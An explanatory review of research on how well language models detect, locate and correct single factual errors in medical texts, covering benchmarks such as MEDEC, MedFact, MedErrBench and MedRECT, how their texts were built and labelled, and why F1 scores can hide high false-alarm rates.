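# How reliably language models detect single factual errors in medical texts

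## Checking a medical text that may contain one error

Medical error detection is the task of deciding whether a medical text contains a factual error. In the version researchers have studied closely since 2024, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) receives a text that is either entirely correct or wrong in exactly one place. The model has to determine whether there is an error, locate it, and sometimes rewrite the faulty sentence. Researchers often make the incorrect texts by inserting one mistake into a correct text, so they know in advance where this injected error is and what it replaced.

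Hospitals are the most obvious users of a reliable checker. In *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) cite a survey from three US health care organisations in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those who did thought it was serious. Language models now draft some of these notes. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) suggest running a checker in the background on both doctors' notes and AI-written reports, with clinicians making the final decisions.

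Publishers of health encyclopaedias and question-and-answer sites have the same problem with text meant for the public. AI developers face it too, because medical chatbots often retrieve web texts and base their answers on them. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*, warn that errors in those texts can harm patients. Developers also use language models to judge other clinical AI systems. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests this practice by planting faults such as wrong doses and wrong patient identifiers. Lay readers can also paste an article into a chatbot and ask whether it is right, without consulting a professional.

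### Detection, localisation and correction

The task took its present form in MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a shared task, or competition in which every team works on the same data and the organisers score the results. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington ran it for a workshop on clinical language processing in Mexico City. Most earlier work on detecting nonsensical statements had dealt with everyday knowledge. The organisers' page, MEDIQA-CORR (2024), gives a reason for moving to medicine: language models learn from web text, some of it written by other language models, and there is too much of it to check by hand. Of the 112 teams that registered, 17 submitted code and results.

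The organisers split the job into three steps, and most later work has kept them:

- Detection is the yes-or-no verdict. The system returns 1 if the text contains an error and 0 if it does not.
- Localisation means naming the sentence that contains the error. For a correct text the right answer is −1.
- Correction means rewriting that sentence so that it is medically right. For a correct text the right answer is "NA".

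A model can give all three answers in one short reply. Each sentence of the text is on its own numbered line. The organisers wrote a prompt (the written instruction to the model) for their own comparison system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It has the model act as a skilled doctor, check every sentence, and return either the single word CORRECT or the number of the faulty sentence followed by a corrected version. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same wording to test newer models on the 925 test texts from the competition's collection of 3,848. Myles and colleagues started from the same prompt a year later. *MedErrBench* (2026) extends the format to Chinese and Arabic.

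A mistake at the first step causes mistakes at the other two. If a model flags a correct text, it will then "correct" a true sentence. One of the competition's scores accounts for this. A system earns a full point for leaving a correct text alone and nothing when its judgment of whether the text contains an error differs from the answer key. The quality of the rewritten sentence counts only when the system flags an error and the answer key lists one.

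MedFact, a collection of 2,116 Chinese texts, uses somewhat different rules. The model gives a verdict and an explanation in free prose, and to localise an error it must pick out the wrong phrase rather than a numbered sentence. Localisation counts only for wrong texts that the model has already flagged. He and colleagues call detection "veracity classification".

### Two published examples

One of the MedFact texts describes varicose veins for a general reader. It mentions heavy limbs, prominent and twisted veins, a dragging sensation in the scrotum, and "intermittent cardiac arrest", then lists complications including ulcers, bleeding and infertility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, correctly identified the cardiac arrest as the error. Its output described cardiac arrest as a life-threatening emergency with no direct causal link to varicose veins.

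That is probably easy for most adults, but the model also had to avoid marking the rest of the text as wrong. Scrotal heaviness and infertility are features of varicocele, a swelling of the veins around the testicle, so a pedantic reader could complain that the text mixes up two conditions. Claude called the rest of the description largely accurate, which matches the answer key.

The other example, which Myles and colleagues reprint, comes from MEDEC. In its three sentences, an investigator is measuring the activity of several enzymes in volunteers, one volunteer shows raised activity of phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase, and the patient is described as having homocystinuria. The last sentence should say that the patient has gout.

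The sentence about homocystinuria is wrong only in light of the sentence before it. Homocystinuria is a real disease, and the sentence is grammatical and, taken alone, neither right nor wrong. The enzyme helps the body make purines. When it is overactive, the body makes too many and breaks them down into uric acid, which can crystallise in the joints as gout. Homocystinuria comes from an unrelated fault in how the body handles an amino acid. A model has to work this out with no hint that the enzyme matters. Most MEDEC texts are also longer, so a model has more to read; this one is among the shortest 1% of the texts with errors in the training data.

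### Why a good exam candidate may be a poor checker

Language models have done well on medical licensing questions for some years. Finding errors in medical notes draws on the same knowledge, so a model that can pass the exam might also be able to do this. MEDEC allows an unusually direct comparison of the two tasks because one part of it consists of exam questions that annotators turned into short case notes.

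One exam question describes a newborn with signs of a broken collarbone after a long labour and asks for the next step. The six options include an MRI scan, surgery, physical therapy and the right answer, pinning the baby's sleeve to the shirt. In the note based on this question, the correct version says that staff pinned the sleeve, and a wrong version would say that they did one of the other things. The note includes neither the question nor the list of options. An exam candidate who is unsure can compare the six answers, rule out the implausible ones and rely on one of the rest being right. A checker sees only one course of action, reported as already taken, among a dozen other statements about birth weight and reflexes, and nothing marks it as the possible error.

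A model can answer a multiple-choice exam question by comparing the listed options, but when it checks a text it has no such list, so it must apply its own standard of truth and decide how far a statement may fall short of that standard before it counts as an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) describes part of the difficulty as distinguishing incorrect decisions from unconventional but clinically appropriate ones. For example, a doctor's note isn't wrong just because a colleague would have ordered a different scan.

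Models do not always make that distinction. One correct MedFact text advises on who should not have a PET/CT scan, an imaging test that uses a radioactive tracer. Its list includes people who have just had a sugary drink and people with claustrophobia. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, flagged the text as wrong on the grounds that these are reasons to postpone or adapt the scan, not absolute bars. That medical reasoning is hard to fault, but o1 failed the task by treating slightly blunt phrasing as a factual error. He and colleagues call this tendency to report errors in correct text "over-criticism".

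One remedy is to state in the prompt that acceptable variations in practice do not count as errors, as in the best prompt that Myles and colleagues obtained for GPT-5. One example in that prompt is a penetrating injury to a blood vessel, after which an ultrasound scan and a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and arm can both be reasonable, so neither counts as an error.

Doctors do not always agree on whether a text contains an error. Another MEDEC text describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and a haemoglobin of 11, and reports that a test for hidden blood in the stool was completed. According to the answer key, the test is the error, and the text should say she was referred for an endoscopy. Ben Abacha and colleagues gave the text to two doctors. One judged it correct, and the other objected to a different problem, a missing follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy.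 Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the text correct, and whether it was wrong depends on whether endoscopy was the only acceptable next step.

### Medical knowledge or the patient's record

"Fact-checking" in medicine can also mean comparing a text with a source document. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system breaks a summary of a hospital stay into single statements, searches the patient's electronic record for facts relevant to each one, and has a language model label the statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed.

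In one worked example, an AI-written summary states that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, it was done for a procedure. The system labelled the statement Not Supported. A checker relying only on medical knowledge would have had no grounds to object, because septic shock is a good reason to intubate a patient.

Checking a text against the patient's record also misses some errors. If a doctor chose the wrong antibiotic and wrote it down, the record will support any summary that repeats the choice. A hospital would therefore want to check a text against the record, to find misreported events, and against medical knowledge, to find bad medical care that the text reports or recommends.

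Chung and colleagues found that their system, using the Llama 3.1 70B model, matched the settled verdict of a panel of clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians' agreement with each other reached at most 88.5%. This result is not comparable to scores on single-error texts, because the model was given the relevant parts of the record. In the varicose veins and gout cases, a model has only the text and what it learned in training.

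The part of MEDEC that comes from real hospital notes falls between the two. Annotators had to make every injected error contradict at least two other parts of the same note. A careful reader can therefore catch these errors partly by looking for contradictions, although recognizing them usually takes medical knowledge.

### How to score a checker

A checker can miss an error or raise a false alarm on a correct text. Measures that combine these two failures cause most of the confusion about how good checkers are. The table shows three invented checkers, each tested on the same 100 texts with an error and 100 correct texts.

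| Checker | Wrong texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 67% | 0.73 | 70% |
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 83% | 0.63 | 70% |
| Always answers "error" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of texts with an error that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of correct texts that it does not flag. The eager checker raised false alarms on 40 of 100 correct texts, so its specificity is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain an error. The eager checker flagged 120 texts, of which 80 contained an error, so its precision is 67%.

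Prevalence is the share of texts in the collection that contain an error, here 50%. Sensitivity is calculated only from texts with an error, and specificity only from texts without one, so a change in prevalence does not by itself change either. Precision does depend on prevalence, and it drops when errors are rarer than in the test.

Two measures boil all this down to a single number. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 50% is what coin-tossing would earn. (Plain accuracy, the share of all texts judged rightly, comes to the same thing when half the texts are wrong.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

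F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The formula leaves out the number of correct texts that the checker rightly passed, so a checker can score well above zero without passing any. The checker in the bottom row answers "error" every time. It catches every wrong text, so its recall is 1, and half its flags are correct, so its precision is 1/2. Its F1 is therefore 2 × ½ × 1 ÷ 1½, or 2/3. Zhang and Beheshti work through the same case in an appendix. More generally, a checker that always answers "error" scores 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. On the MEDEC test set, where 51.3% of the texts are wrong, this comes to 0.68.

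On balanced data, a checker that flags every text as wrong without reading it gets an F1 of 0.67. The cautious checker in the table gets a lower F1, even though it has some ability to tell wrong texts from correct ones. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, with 70% for the cautious checker and 50% for the one that flags everything.

Real models come close to the bottom row. He and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, on the 1,058 wrong and 1,058 correct texts in MedFact. With the basic prompt, it flagged 97% of the wrong texts with 51% precision, which implies it also flagged about 1,000 of the correct ones. Its F1 was 0.666, slightly below what it would have scored by answering "error" every time.

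## How the test texts are made and labelled

Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor score on MedFact depends partly on which texts the researchers chose and which ones they labelled as wrong. MEDEC, *MedErrBench* and MedFact differ in how their texts were chosen and labelled. Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) built a fourth collection, *MEDRECT*, in Japanese and English.

| Collection | Language | Texts | With an error | Where the texts come from |
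|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, MS part | English | 3,360 | 1,849 | Medical licensing questions |
| MEDEC, UW part | English | 488 | 244 | Hospital notes |
| *MedErrBench* | English, Chinese, Arabic | 2,506 | 1,273 | Exam questions, plus some clinicians' cases |
| MedRECT, Japanese part | Japanese | 663 | 367 | National licensing exams |
| MedRECT, English part | English | 458 | 243 | MEDEC's MS part |
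| MedFact | Chinese | 2,116 | 1,058 | Medical encyclopaedia, question-and-answer pages, forums |

### Planting errors in exam cases and hospital notes

For the MS part of MEDEC, Ben Abacha and colleagues started from MedQA, a public collection of licensing exam questions. Four annotators with medical backgrounds removed questions that had a wrong answer, were ambiguous or lacked information needed to answer them. They then wrote the right answer or a wrong one into the case as a plain statement, as with the newborn's pinned sleeve. The statement could go in the middle of the case or at the end, so each case had several versions. The researchers picked one correct and one wrong version at random.

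Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt students who half know the subject, so these errors are harder to spot than random ones would be. They are also rather predictable, because the planted statement is always a diagnosis, the cause of an infection, or something that staff did or recommended. A checker that has learned this pattern can skip details such as birth weight and reflexes and go straight to the sentence that reports a conclusion. That should help it locate errors more than detect them, because the correct texts contain such a sentence too.

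The UW part contains real notes written at three University of Washington hospital systems between 2009 and 2021. The researchers drew 488 at random from 17,453 passages that summarise a patient's condition and give the reasons for treatment. Four medical students altered 244 of them. Software marked the medical terms in each note, and a student picked one (or marked a different phrase) and replaced it with a similar but different concept. A program that did not see the note could suggest replacements, but the students made the final choice. The team enforced the rule that an error must contradict two other parts of the note by having the students justify each error.

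The other 244 notes count as correct because nobody altered them. Ben Abacha and colleagues do not mention anyone checking these notes for the original doctors' mistakes. Some may well contain real errors, and a model that finds one gets marked down for a false alarm.

The MS part has two versions of the same case, so researchers can test whether a model distinguishes a wrong text from its corrected version. Zhang and Beheshti recommend this kind of test over the usual scores. The UW part doesn't allow it, because its wrong and correct texts are notes about different patients.

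### Using language models to write the cases

*MedErrBench* uses much the same method for 1,024 English, 1,000 Chinese and 482 Arabic texts, which are not translations of one another. For each exam question, the researchers kept the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, then had a language model write each into a full case note. They also expanded MEDEC's five error types to ten by adding laboratory values, physiology, histology (the microscopic structure of tissue), anatomy and epidemiology. Clinicians supplied cases for the error types that the exam questions lacked.

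Native speakers then checked the notes for details that the language model had made up, and two clinicians reviewed every text. They found a fair amount to fix:

- In the English test set, 7.5% of the texts had the wrong label, most often because someone had confused "management" with "treatment". This affects results for each error type but not the verdict on the text.
- In the Chinese set, one clinician found problems in 5% of the texts and the other in 6.5%. Units of measurement were the most common complaint.
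- In the Arabic set, about 12% of the texts had medical problems, including outdated procedures and "corrections" that were themselves inappropriate. Another 5% had spelling mistakes.

The team revised the texts in which either clinician found a problem, so these figures mostly describe the drafts. They also suggest what problems may remain in a collection that no clinician has read in full. Annotators rated 65% of the English texts as hard but only 16% of the Arabic ones, so a gap in scores between the languages could come from this difference in difficulty.

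Iwase and colleagues automated nearly all the work on the Japanese part of MedRECT. They took 287 clinical questions from the 2024 and 2025 licensing exams, and two language models turned the answer options into 2,792 case notes. Eight other models, some run in more than one mode for a total of 11 configurations, then tried to judge whether each text contained an error and, if so, find it. The researchers kept texts that at least one and at most seven configurations got fully right, but dropped those in which models often recognized that there was an error but failed to locate it. That left 1,057 texts, or 720 after removing duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro screened these for faults such as a second error, and 663 passed.

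No clinician systematically checked the result. The first author, a medical student, inspected samples throughout and adjusted the prompts and thresholds. The team took the English cases from MEDEC's MS part, running a similar screen on its 597 test texts and keeping 458.

### Finding errors in existing health articles

MedFact's errors are of a different kind, because the annotators looked for mistakes in existing texts instead of planting them. He and colleagues obtained 27,116 Chinese texts from a commercial partner, mainly from its unpublished medical encyclopaedia, and cut them down in five steps:

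1. Seven language models voted on whether each text was too simple, too specialised or too garbled to use. Medical experts reviewed 5% samples over three rounds, and the researchers put the experts' judgments into the next round's prompt as examples. Agreement between the models and the experts rose from 70% to 96%, and 6,405 texts remained.
2. Three licensed medical professionals judged each text correct or incorrect. If it was incorrect, they marked the wrong phrase and suggested a correction.
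3. The same seven models judged the texts. The researchers removed every text that all seven got right, a step they call hard-case mining. They also removed near-duplicates, which left 2,862 texts.
4. A model chosen at random from the seven paraphrased each text and took out personal details.
5. Medical professionals checked that the paraphrase had kept the original meaning and that the labels still held. They corrected or discarded the failures, and 2,116 texts remained.

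For a publisher of health articles, this is probably the most realistic of the four collections, because people who write about health made mistakes like these without being asked to. It's still quite different from the publisher's actual problem, because half the texts contain an error, presumably far more than in a real encyclopaedia, and other models partly wrote the wording used in the test.

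### How filtering changes the scores

Hard-case mining removed only texts that all seven models had judged correctly, so it lowered every model's accuracy. He and colleagues don't report how many texts they removed for this reason and how many as near-duplicates, so the effect can't be reversed exactly, but a rough upper limit is easy to work out.

Together, the two filters removed 3,543 of the 6,405 texts, leaving 2,862. If one of the seven models is right on 60% of the remaining texts (1,717), and the whole panel was right on every removed text, that model would have been right on 82% of the original set (5,260 texts). The real figure is probably lower, since some texts were removed only because they were duplicates. Even so, MedFact scores could greatly understate how well these models do on ordinary health text.

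This matters most for false alarms. The mining kept a correct text only if at least one of the seven models flagged it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven, and in the finished test it flagged more texts than any other model. If it also flagged the most during the mining, the other six would have passed many of the correct texts that it passed, and the researchers would have discarded them. Most of the remaining correct texts would then be ones that Gemini had already flagged. Its false-alarm rate of about 95% on MedFact is therefore likely to be higher than its rate on unfiltered articles. The seven models are also at some disadvantage against models such as OpenAI's o3, which had no part in choosing the texts.

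Hard-case mining can also increase the share of wrong labels. A good model will disagree with a wrong label, so the text looks hard and is kept. If 2% of the 6,405 labels had been wrong, and all 128 of those texts had been kept, they would have made up 4.5% of the 2,862. The final review gave the professionals a second chance to catch such cases, but the number they found has not been published.

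MedRECT's filter, unlike MedFact's, removes the texts that no configuration solved as well as the easy ones. Removing the unsolved texts probably gets rid of some bad labels along with some very hard cases. Removing the easy ones lowers scores, as in MedFact. Both filters also tie the difficulty of the test to the models that did the filtering, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so a text that only some of those models solved may be easy for a newer one.

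### Omissions and the one-error rule

In MEDEC, MedErrBench and MedRECT, an error is a false statement that replaces a true one. A lot of bad health information contains no such error. For example, a leaflet can recommend a drug without mentioning that pregnant women must avoid it, even though every sentence in the leaflet is true. One of MedFact's eight error types covers missing safety warnings, but it also covers flawed reasoning and misstated risks, and it accounts for only 34 of the 1,058 wrong texts. Scores on these collections are therefore almost no guide to whether a model notices what a text has left out.

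A model may lose points for noticing that a correct text lacks a result a doctor would want. One correct text in MedRECT describes a woman with weak shoulders and a rash around her eyes. Her doctors diagnose dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, after a blood count and a basic metabolic panel come back normal. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, flagged the text and rewrote the sentence about the test results to say that blood tests showed raised muscle enzymes. A doctor would usually want that result before making the diagnosis, so flagging the text was reasonable. But the text contains no false statement, and the answer key lists it as correct.

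The limit of one error per text is also artificial. The usual prompt states that the text is either correct or contains one error, so the model can compare the sentences and pick the most suspicious. A real article could contain any number of errors. For detection alone, one error is the hardest case, because a text with five gives the model five chances to notice that something is wrong. These collections don't test whether a model can find all five. Iwase and colleagues also point out that a real error may span several sentences, or be noticeable only when a reader compares distant parts of a document.

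### Whether models have already seen the texts

MedQA has been public since 2020, so a model may have been trained on its questions and answers. A model that has memorized the answer to a case can detect a note with a different diagnosis, with little need to check the note's reasoning. The MS part of MEDEC is also public, so newer models may have been trained on the altered versions as well. Access to the UW notes requires a signed data agreement.

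Ben Abacha and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, which judged 73% of the public MS texts correctly but only 58% of the private UW notes. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the private notes, with 75% against 68% on the public texts. The two parts contain different kinds of writing and error, and either difference could produce a gap, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against memorisation.

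To avoid the problem, He and colleagues used unpublished sources, and they also tested for it. They gave nine models the first half of each MedFact text, asked them to continue it, and compared the continuation with the real second half. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, shows how many words two passages share, from 0 for none to 1 for all. No model scored above 0.155, and the researchers concluded that the models had largely not seen the texts.

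This is decent evidence that the models had not memorised the test texts word for word, but it can't rule out much more than that. The researchers had paraphrased the texts before the test, so a model that had memorised the original article could still have produced a continuation worded differently from the test text. They report no comparison score for texts that the models were known to have read, so it is hard to judge how low 0.155 is. A model might also have learned the same facts from other encyclopaedias, although a medical checker should have that knowledge. The result covers only the models they tested, and later models could have trained on the collection, which He and colleagues now distribute.

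### When doctors disagree with the answer key

All these scores rest on the assumption that the answer key is correct. To see how people would do, Ben Abacha and colleagues had two doctors check 569 of the 925 MEDEC test texts without the answers. Both doctors checked 242 of these texts. In 69.0% of the shared texts, they agreed on whether there was an error, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses. In 57.9%, they agreed on which sentence contained the error or that there was none.

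On the remaining 75 texts, one doctor reported an error and the other did not, so the answer key has to contradict one of them each time. Their average accuracy on the shared texts therefore could not have been higher than 84.5% with any key. The key may still be right on those 75, since either doctor could have missed something. Ben Abacha and colleagues accept that medical professionals may disagree about the exam-based cases.

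Some labels are plainly faulty, though. Iwase and colleagues dropped 139 of the 597 MS texts from their English set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged 98 of these as unclear on whether a statement was medically right or wrong. One text that MEDEC lists as correct gives a patient's height as "5 ft 40 in", an impossible height. Another text listed as correct gives an LDL cholesterol of 130, but the standard formula gives 208 from the text's other values. If a model flags either mistake, MEDEC counts it as a false alarm.

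Iwase and colleagues report F1 for 14 model configurations, all of which scored higher on the screened texts than on the full set. The gains ranged from about 0.005 to 0.07, with o3 rising from 0.783 to 0.852. Better labels may not account for all of the gain, because Gemini chose which texts to drop, and texts that are hard for Gemini may be hard for other models for similar reasons.

A model that raises a false alarm may have invented an error, but it may also have caught a real one that the annotators missed or taken one side of a question on which doctors disagree. Human results give a rough idea of how many false alarms might have these other explanations. He and colleagues gave the MedFact test to medical professionals, whose average scores imply that they flagged about 22% of the correct texts. A model with a similar false-alarm rate might be objecting to many of the same debatable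 sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 95% is much too high to explain that way, even if hard-case mining inflated it.

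## How often models judge a text correctly

The leading models of 2025 flagged most texts that contained an error. They did much worse on correct texts, and several wrongly flagged more than half. Most papers report accuracy or F1, which combine the two results, so readers often have to work out how many correct texts a model passed.

### Chinese health articles

He and colleagues report precision and recall for 20 models on MedFact, but not specificity. Because the collection has 1,058 wrong texts and 1,058 correct ones, specificity follows from the other two figures. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the basic prompt, the working is:

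1. Recall was 0.9707, so the model flagged 1,027 of the 1,058 wrong texts.
2. Precision was 0.5067, so those 1,027 texts made up 50.67% of everything it flagged. It must have flagged 2,027 texts in all.
3. The other 1,000 flagged texts were correct, which leaves 58 correct texts that it passed.
4. Its specificity was 58 ÷ 1,058, or about 5%.

For any collection in which half the texts are wrong, the same steps reduce to one line:

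specificity = 1 − recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The table shows the results for six models, the average of three medical professionals, and a checker that always answers "error". All the models received the basic prompt.

| Checker | Released | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 0.507 | 0.971 | 0.666 | 5% | 51% |
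| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 0.560 | 0.896 | 0.689 | 29% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 0.606 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 48% | 64% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking (ByteDance) | 2025 | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.714 | 63% | 69% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2024 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.671 | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (Alibaba) | 2024 | 0.826 | 0.379 | 0.520 | 92% | 65% |
| Medical professionals | – | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 78% | 76% |
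| Always "error" | – | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0% | 50% |

Gemini flagged 97% of the texts with errors and 95% of the correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two in this collection. Its F1 is within a thousandth of the score it would have got by flagging every text.

F1 is also misleading for the rest of the table. o3 has a slightly higher F1 than o1, but it flagged about 70% of the correct texts, compared with 25% for o1, and its balanced accuracy is much lower. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the lowest F1 of all 20 models because it missed most of the errors, but it raised so few false alarms that its balanced accuracy is slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and clearly higher than o3's.

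None of the 20 models exceeded about 69% balanced accuracy with this prompt, compared with 76% for the professionals. The professionals missed about a quarter of the errors. Gemini, o3, Claude and Doubao missed fewer, but they flagged more of the correct texts as wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct flagged fewer correct texts than the professionals did, and o1 flagged only slightly more, but both models missed more errors than the professionals.

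Part of this gap may come from hard-case mining, which removed texts that were easy for models but not those that were easy for people. The gap might therefore be smaller on ordinary health articles than in the table.

### Exam cases and hospital notes

Myles and colleagues ran four leading models of 2025 on MEDEC three times each with the benchmark's standard prompt. They report accuracy, which is close to balanced accuracy here because 51% of the test texts contain an error. The table adds two models from 2024 and the two doctors, whose scores come from Ben Abacha and colleagues.

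| Checker | Released | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 2025 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2024 | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2024 | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |
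| First doctor | – | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Second doctor | – | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

Grok-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored too close together to rank, because with 925 texts, the choice of texts could move a score by about three points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored barely above the 51% that a checker would get by always answering "error".

The newer models did no better than the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about four points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 matched o1-preview. Models generally became more capable between 2024 and 2025, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole problem. GPT-5 also reached 78.5% when Myles and colleagues gave it a better prompt.

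Both doctors did better overall than all four 2025 models, although the second doctor's lead over Grok-4 was only about four points. On the exam-based texts, GPT-5 and Grok-4 scored slightly higher than the second doctor. These comparisons are rough because there were only two doctors, and each read only part of the test set, while the models judged all of it. The doctors' scores also differed by eight points, which is more than the gap between the second doctor and most of the models, so "doctor-level" accuracy could vary considerably depending on the doctor.

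The two doctors scored about the same on average on real hospital notes as on exam cases, though the first did five points worse on the notes and the second eight points better. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o1-preview both scored about 15 points lower on the notes, while both Claude models scored seven to ten points higher. Two models from each company are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that hospital notes are not harder for language models in general.

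A drop this large can leave a model little better than guessing. Exactly half the hospital notes in the test set contain an error, so GPT-5's accuracy of 57.6% is less than eight points above chance. At that accuracy, its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 115%. If GPT-5 caught roughly 96% of the errors in the notes, as it does in exam cases, it passed only about a fifth of the unaltered notes.

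### Similar accuracy, opposite mistakes

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, were almost equally accurate when Iwase and colleagues tested them on the 597 exam-based texts in MEDEC, scoring 71.7% and 72.9%. Iwase and colleagues also report F1 scores, which can be combined with accuracy and the numbers of wrong and correct texts to work out how often each model missed an error and how often it flagged a correct text. There are 311 wrong texts and 286 correct ones, according to *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

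F1 can be written in terms of counts, where *c* is the number of wrong texts the model flagged and *m* is the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind:

F1 = 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + *m*)

GPT-5 misjudged 169 of the 597 texts (28.3%). Combined with its F1 score of 0.780, this means it flagged 300 of the 311 texts that contained an error and missed 11. The other 158 mistakes were false alarms, so it passed 128 of the 286 correct texts.

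| Model (all 2025) | F1 | Accuracy | Wrong texts flagged | Correct texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort (OpenAI) | 0.733 | 62.5% | 99% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.780 | 71.7% | 96% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 0.671 | 54.6% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.737 | 67.2% | 88% | 44% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.783 | 75.0% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.726 | 72.9% | 69% | 77% |

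GPT-5 missed hardly any errors but flagged more than half of the correct texts as containing one. GPT-4.1 missed almost a third of the errors and flagged fewer than a quarter of the correct texts. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so a hospital that compared the models on accuracy alone would not see this difference.

Rounding in the published scores changes these percentages by only about a point. By direct count, Myles and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, flagged 76.2% of the correct texts in the same test set under the standard prompt. Calculating the share from the figures that Iwase and colleagues report for that model, in its reasoning mode, gives 75%.

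In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast on all 925 texts, including the hospital notes. With ten randomly chosen solved examples in each prompt, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 71.1% and GPT-4.1 had 71.2%. Summed across error types, GPT-5 flagged 455 of the 475 wrong texts and GPT-4.1 flagged 320. Their accuracies imply about 247 false alarms by GPT-5 and 110 by GPT-4.1 on the 450 correct texts.

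Ahmed and colleagues argue that GPT-5 is particularly valuable where a missed error would do more harm than a false alarm. In their results, GPT-5 caught 135 more errors than GPT-4.1 but raised 137 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check, but the ratio of about one to one depends on half the texts containing errors. If errors were rarer, GPT-5 would raise many more additional false alarms for each additional error it caught.

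The two doctors were about as good at catching errors as at passing correct texts. Ahmed and colleagues reprint the share of errors that each doctor flagged, by type. Weighted by how often each type occurs in the test set, these shares come to about 81% for the first doctor and 71% for the second. Their overall accuracies then imply that they passed roughly 78% and 72% of the correct texts. These last two figures are approximate because each doctor saw only part of the test set, but they are close to the 78% for the professionals in MedFact. GPT-4.1 had a similar balance of mistakes, catching 69% of the errors and passing 77% of the correct texts. GPT-5 caught more errors than either doctor, but it flagged about 55% of the correct texts, compared with roughly 22% and 28% for the doctors.

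### Japanese exam cases and screened English ones

MedRECT helps check whether these results depend on MEDEC's faulty labels, because Iwase and colleagues screened its English part for unclear and inconsistent texts. They tested 11 models in 17 configurations, counting different reasoning settings and one version with extra training separately, and reported F1 for detection. Always answering "error" would score 0.713 on the Japanese texts and 0.693 on the English ones.

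| Model (all 2025) | F1, Japanese | F1, English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| o3 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.818 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.658 | 0.789 |
| Always "error" | 0.713 | 0.693 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest in Japanese, and o3 scored highest in English. In Japanese, eight of the 17 configurations scored below the checker that always answers "error", compared with three in English. A cautious model such as GPT-4.1 can have a lower F1 than this checker and still be better than guessing.

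Iwase and colleagues do not report accuracy for these two sets, so sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated exactly, but the results they do report are enough to set limits for GPT-5. It named the right sentence in 96.3% of the English texts that contained an error, so it must have flagged at least that many. Given its F1, it must also have flagged between 44% and 50% of the correct texts. On the unscreened exam-based texts, it flagged 55% of the correct ones. Removing the doubtful texts therefore helped a little, but most of GPT-5's false alarms were on texts that had passed the screening.

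The same reasoning gives a wider range for the Japanese texts. GPT-5 flagged at least 84% of the incorrect ones and at least 46% of the correct ones.

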